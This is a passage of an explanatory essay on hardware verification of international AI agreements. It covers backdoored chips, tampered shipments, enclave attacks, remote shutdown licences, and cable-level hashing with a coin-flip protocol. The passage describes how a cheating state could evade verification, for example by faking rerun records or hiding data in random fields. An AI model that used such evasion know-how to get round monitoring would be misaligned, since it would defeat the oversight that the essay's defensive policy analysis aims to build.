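Choosing the constant openly would have prevented the problem with Dual EC, but a chip's key has to stay secret, so the vendor cannot prove its honesty by showing how it made the key. Gloria Z suggests spreading the trust by requiring keys from several parties. She also mentions physically unclonable functions, circuits that derive a key from tiny accidental differences between chips, so that the factory does not choose it. The verifier would still have to confirm that the circuit worked this way and that nobody had read out the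 key during testing.

Publishing the design would help more with the fixed constants and the circuit, but Aarne and Petrie doubt that it would be enough. They point to speculation that the NSA deliberately weakened DES and Dual EC, and warn that a subtle backdoor introduced at the design stage could be hard for reviewers to spot. They propose that the rival states justify every design choice to each other. The unexplained point in Dual EC would have failed such a review. They accept that a very suspicious state might still insist on jointly developing a completely new design.

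Aarne and Petrie expect the enclosure to be harder to agree on than the processor. Engineers can sometimes prove mathematically that a program or logic circuit meets its specification, but they have no comparable proof that an enclosure will resist all physical tampering.

### Access that a third party takes over

Juniper's intruders replaced one constant and gained the access that whoever chose the original might have had. Under an AI agreement, the same verification software might run on most of the advanced chips in both countries, so a third state that gained control of the updates could reach all of those chips. In the design by Petrie and colleagues, chips might have to install an update every three months or stop working. This would close known security holes quickly but also give an intruder regular opportunities to insert a change.

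The two states would be better placed than Juniper's customers to notice a malicious code change. Juniper alone held the source code, and the altered constant went undiscovered for about three years. If both states reviewed open code and calculated the expected measurement themselves, any change made after they approved the code would produce a different measurement. They could still miss a harmless-looking change made before they approved it.

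Keeping the software small would help the reviewers. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* contrasts Linux, which has millions of lines of code, with open-source programs that can isolate workloads on the same machine using tens of thousands. A security expert interviewed for the paper thought that such a program, once extensively audited, would be suitable even for high-stakes uses.

Open designs also contain mistakes, which a third party can exploit just as it could a backdoor. *Mjolnir* (2026) examines 34 known security-relevant bugs in the core firmware of Caliptra, an open design for a root of trust. Fifteen fell into categories such as missing authorization and faulty signature checks. Openness helped researchers study these bugs, but some flaws in a root of trust can never be patched because part of the code is permanently fixed in the chip.

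Replacing 4 million chips, roughly the number of data-centre processors that Nvidia shipped in 2023, would cost $120 billion at $30,000 each, according to *Verifying International Agreements on AI*. The paper also expresses doubt that the security features in current and next-generation AI chips will withstand attacks by states. It cites Intel's count of 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in Intel's and AMD's enclave and root-of-trust technologies.

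### One altered chip in a shipment

The NSA reached Syria's telephone network by altering equipment on its way to the customer. An agency working for the verifier could do the same to a shipment of AI chips. Aarne and Petrie point out that stealing a finished model might take only one compromised chip, whereas training a forbidden model would take many.

Because of this difference, random inspection is a much better defence against large-scale cheating than against theft. Aarne and Petrie propose testing about one finished device in 1,000, which would give a 63 per cent chance of catching at least one of 1,000 altered devices. If the agency had altered only one device, the chance of catching it would be 0.1 per cent.

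They would also ship the devices in tamper-evident packaging and assign them to customers at random, so that an attacker who had altered a batch at the factory could not choose which customer received it. Random assignment would not stop an agency that opened the parcel after it was addressed, as the NSA did.

In the Syrian case, however, the owner of the equipment wanted it intact. A prover that intends to cheat wants to tamper with its own chips and can take as long as it likes. Researchers have shown that people with physical access to a machine can sometimes extract the secrets of its enclaves, for example by tapping the connection between the processor and its memory. Petrie and colleagues propose an enclosure that would erase the signing key if opened. Aarne and Petrie would add cameras, inspections of chips chosen without notice, and a log of every period when a chip was switched off,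 each of which the owner would have to explain.

The prover would suspect the inspectors too. In nuclear arms control, representatives of the inspected state accompany the inspectors throughout, and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* recommends the same practice for AI agreements.

### An accusation that nobody can settle

The Supermicro dispute has continued because nobody has produced an altered board, and China's regulator published no test that others could repeat on an H20. States could have the same argument about a verification chip. A state that wanted to leave an agreement could claim to have found a backdoor, and its rival could not prove there was none. An intelligence service that found a real backdoor might prefer to say nothing, to protect its source or to exploit the backdoor.

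Supermicro and Bloomberg had no agreed procedure for resolving their dispute, but two states that expect accusations can decide beforehand what evidence would count and who would examine it. Aarne and Petrie suggest giving security researchers randomly selected devices to attack, so that samples would be available before anyone made an accusation. For ambiguous findings, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* proposes that the verifier first ask for clarification, then investigate, then demand more intrusive checks or a temporary halt to the computers in question.

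The same paper raises the possibility of keeping some verification methods secret, since a cheating state could prepare for methods it knew about. Secrecy might deter violations, but it could also recreate the problem with the Supermicro allegations, because nobody else could check an accusation based on a secret test.

A jointly trusted data centre would make some accusations matter less. The prover would declare what its main data centres had computed, and a small separate cluster would repeat randomly chosen parts of that work for the verifier. The verifier would supply and protect the cluster's chips, so the prover could not have rigged them. The prover would control everything that left the building, including radio signals, so a backdoor in the chips would have great difficulty sending secrets to the verifier. If the results matched, the evidence for that work would not depend on the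 disputed chips.

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, call mutually trusted computers of this kind "a tall order". A simpler alternative is to test a model inside an enclave, but they warn that existing AI chips may not be secure enough for this against well-resourced states. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* proposes repeating the calculations on several different systems. A backdoor in one would show up as a disagreement between their results, unless the others shared it.

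Rerunning declared work cannot reveal work that the prover never declared. A matching result also does not prove that the prover's records are genuine, because a prover might construct false records that give the right answer when rerun. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* lists tests for such records among the unsolved research problems.

### A control that everyone knows about

The Clipper chip and the Chip Security Act show that buyers can distrust a control even when the government announces it. Enclave verification would also be announced, but the state proving its compliance would worry, as foreign chip buyers do, that the chip has undisclosed functions or that a later update could change what it does.

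The most sensitive possibility is a remote shutdown. Petrie and colleagues' guarantee processor could be limited to reporting, or it could also enforce rules, for instance by blocking a large training job that lacks a current licence. Anyone from the chip's owner to a group of states could control the rules. Enforcement would prevent violations rather than just reveal them, but, like the licences in Representative Foster's planned bill, it would let the issuer shut down a rival's chips. Aarne and Petrie reject letting each bloc build the other's guarantee processors because a deliberate flaw in the licensing mechanism could let one bloc restrict the other's chips, although they think the arrangement might work for enclosures.

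Clipper is an imperfect comparison because it gave one government access to other people's conversations. Under an AI agreement, each state would consent to inspection by the other on the same terms. Those terms might not be equal in practice, however, if one state's companies made nearly all the chips.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes a compromise in which the prover would issue its own licences from a small group of designated chips, and the verifier would monitor all communication with them. The verifier would learn of every licence but would not have the power to refuse one, which is the power a buyer has most reason to fear. Punishment would therefore be left to diplomacy and sanctions. The prover would keep spare licensing chips in secure places in case of sabotage.

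### Safeguards around chips that neither side trusts

Some recent proposals assume the states will never agree on a trustworthy chip. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) places its safeguards on the cables between a data centre and the outside world. It reports that a 2026 survey by Ilhan and others found no single way of checking a chip's design and manufacture sufficient against a highly capable adversary.

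Their device would hash all the data entering or leaving and send only the hashes to the verifier. The verifier could later pick some hashes and require the prover to produce the matching data in a separate facility, which would check it without showing it to the verifier. If the prover had misreported one record in 1,000, about 3,200 random challenges would have a 96 per cent chance of detecting the misreporting.

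The verifier needs to know that the hashes are genuine, and the prover needs to know that no other data is leaving with them. Cankaya and colleagues use passive optical splitters, simple components that divide a beam of light between two fibres. The prover can read the same signal the verifier receives and recalculate the hashes, but cannot interfere with the verifier's copy. Each side still relies on some equipment, but they do not need a processor that both trust.

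Random numbers need special treatment. Network messages contain fields that must be unpredictable for security, and a dishonest machine could use them to smuggle out information, much as the nonces in Juniper's VPN revealed the state of its generator. The device would overwrite these fields with numbers that the two states had produced together by a "coin-flip" protocol. In its usual form, this works as follows:

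1. The first state chooses a long random number a and sends the second only its hash, H(a).
2. The second state chooses a random number b and sends it to the first.
3. The first state reveals a, and the second checks it against the hash.
4. Both use a ⊕ b as the result.

If either state chooses its input honestly, the other cannot steer the result. The second state must choose its input, b, before it sees the first state's input, a, so it cannot cancel a out as a malicious RDRAND could have cancelled the other inputs in Linux. The first state could still refuse to reveal a if it disliked the result, so the states would have to treat a refusal as a violation.

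This approach does not rely on the vendor's certificates, but it monitors only the cables. It would stop the prover from sending the results of a forbidden job out through those cables, but not from running the job inside the data centre. Someone could still carry the results out on a disk or transmit them by radio, so the system depends on guards and physical monitoring. Permitted messages might also contain hidden information, a problem Cankaya and colleagues leave to rules about what the data centre may send.

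Their device is a design that nobody has yet tested against a state. They expect a demonstration version to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months, plus relatively cheap parts. Scher and Thiergart argue that physical inspection can often replace technology that is not ready, but a state would then have to let its rival's inspectors into some of its most valuable buildings.
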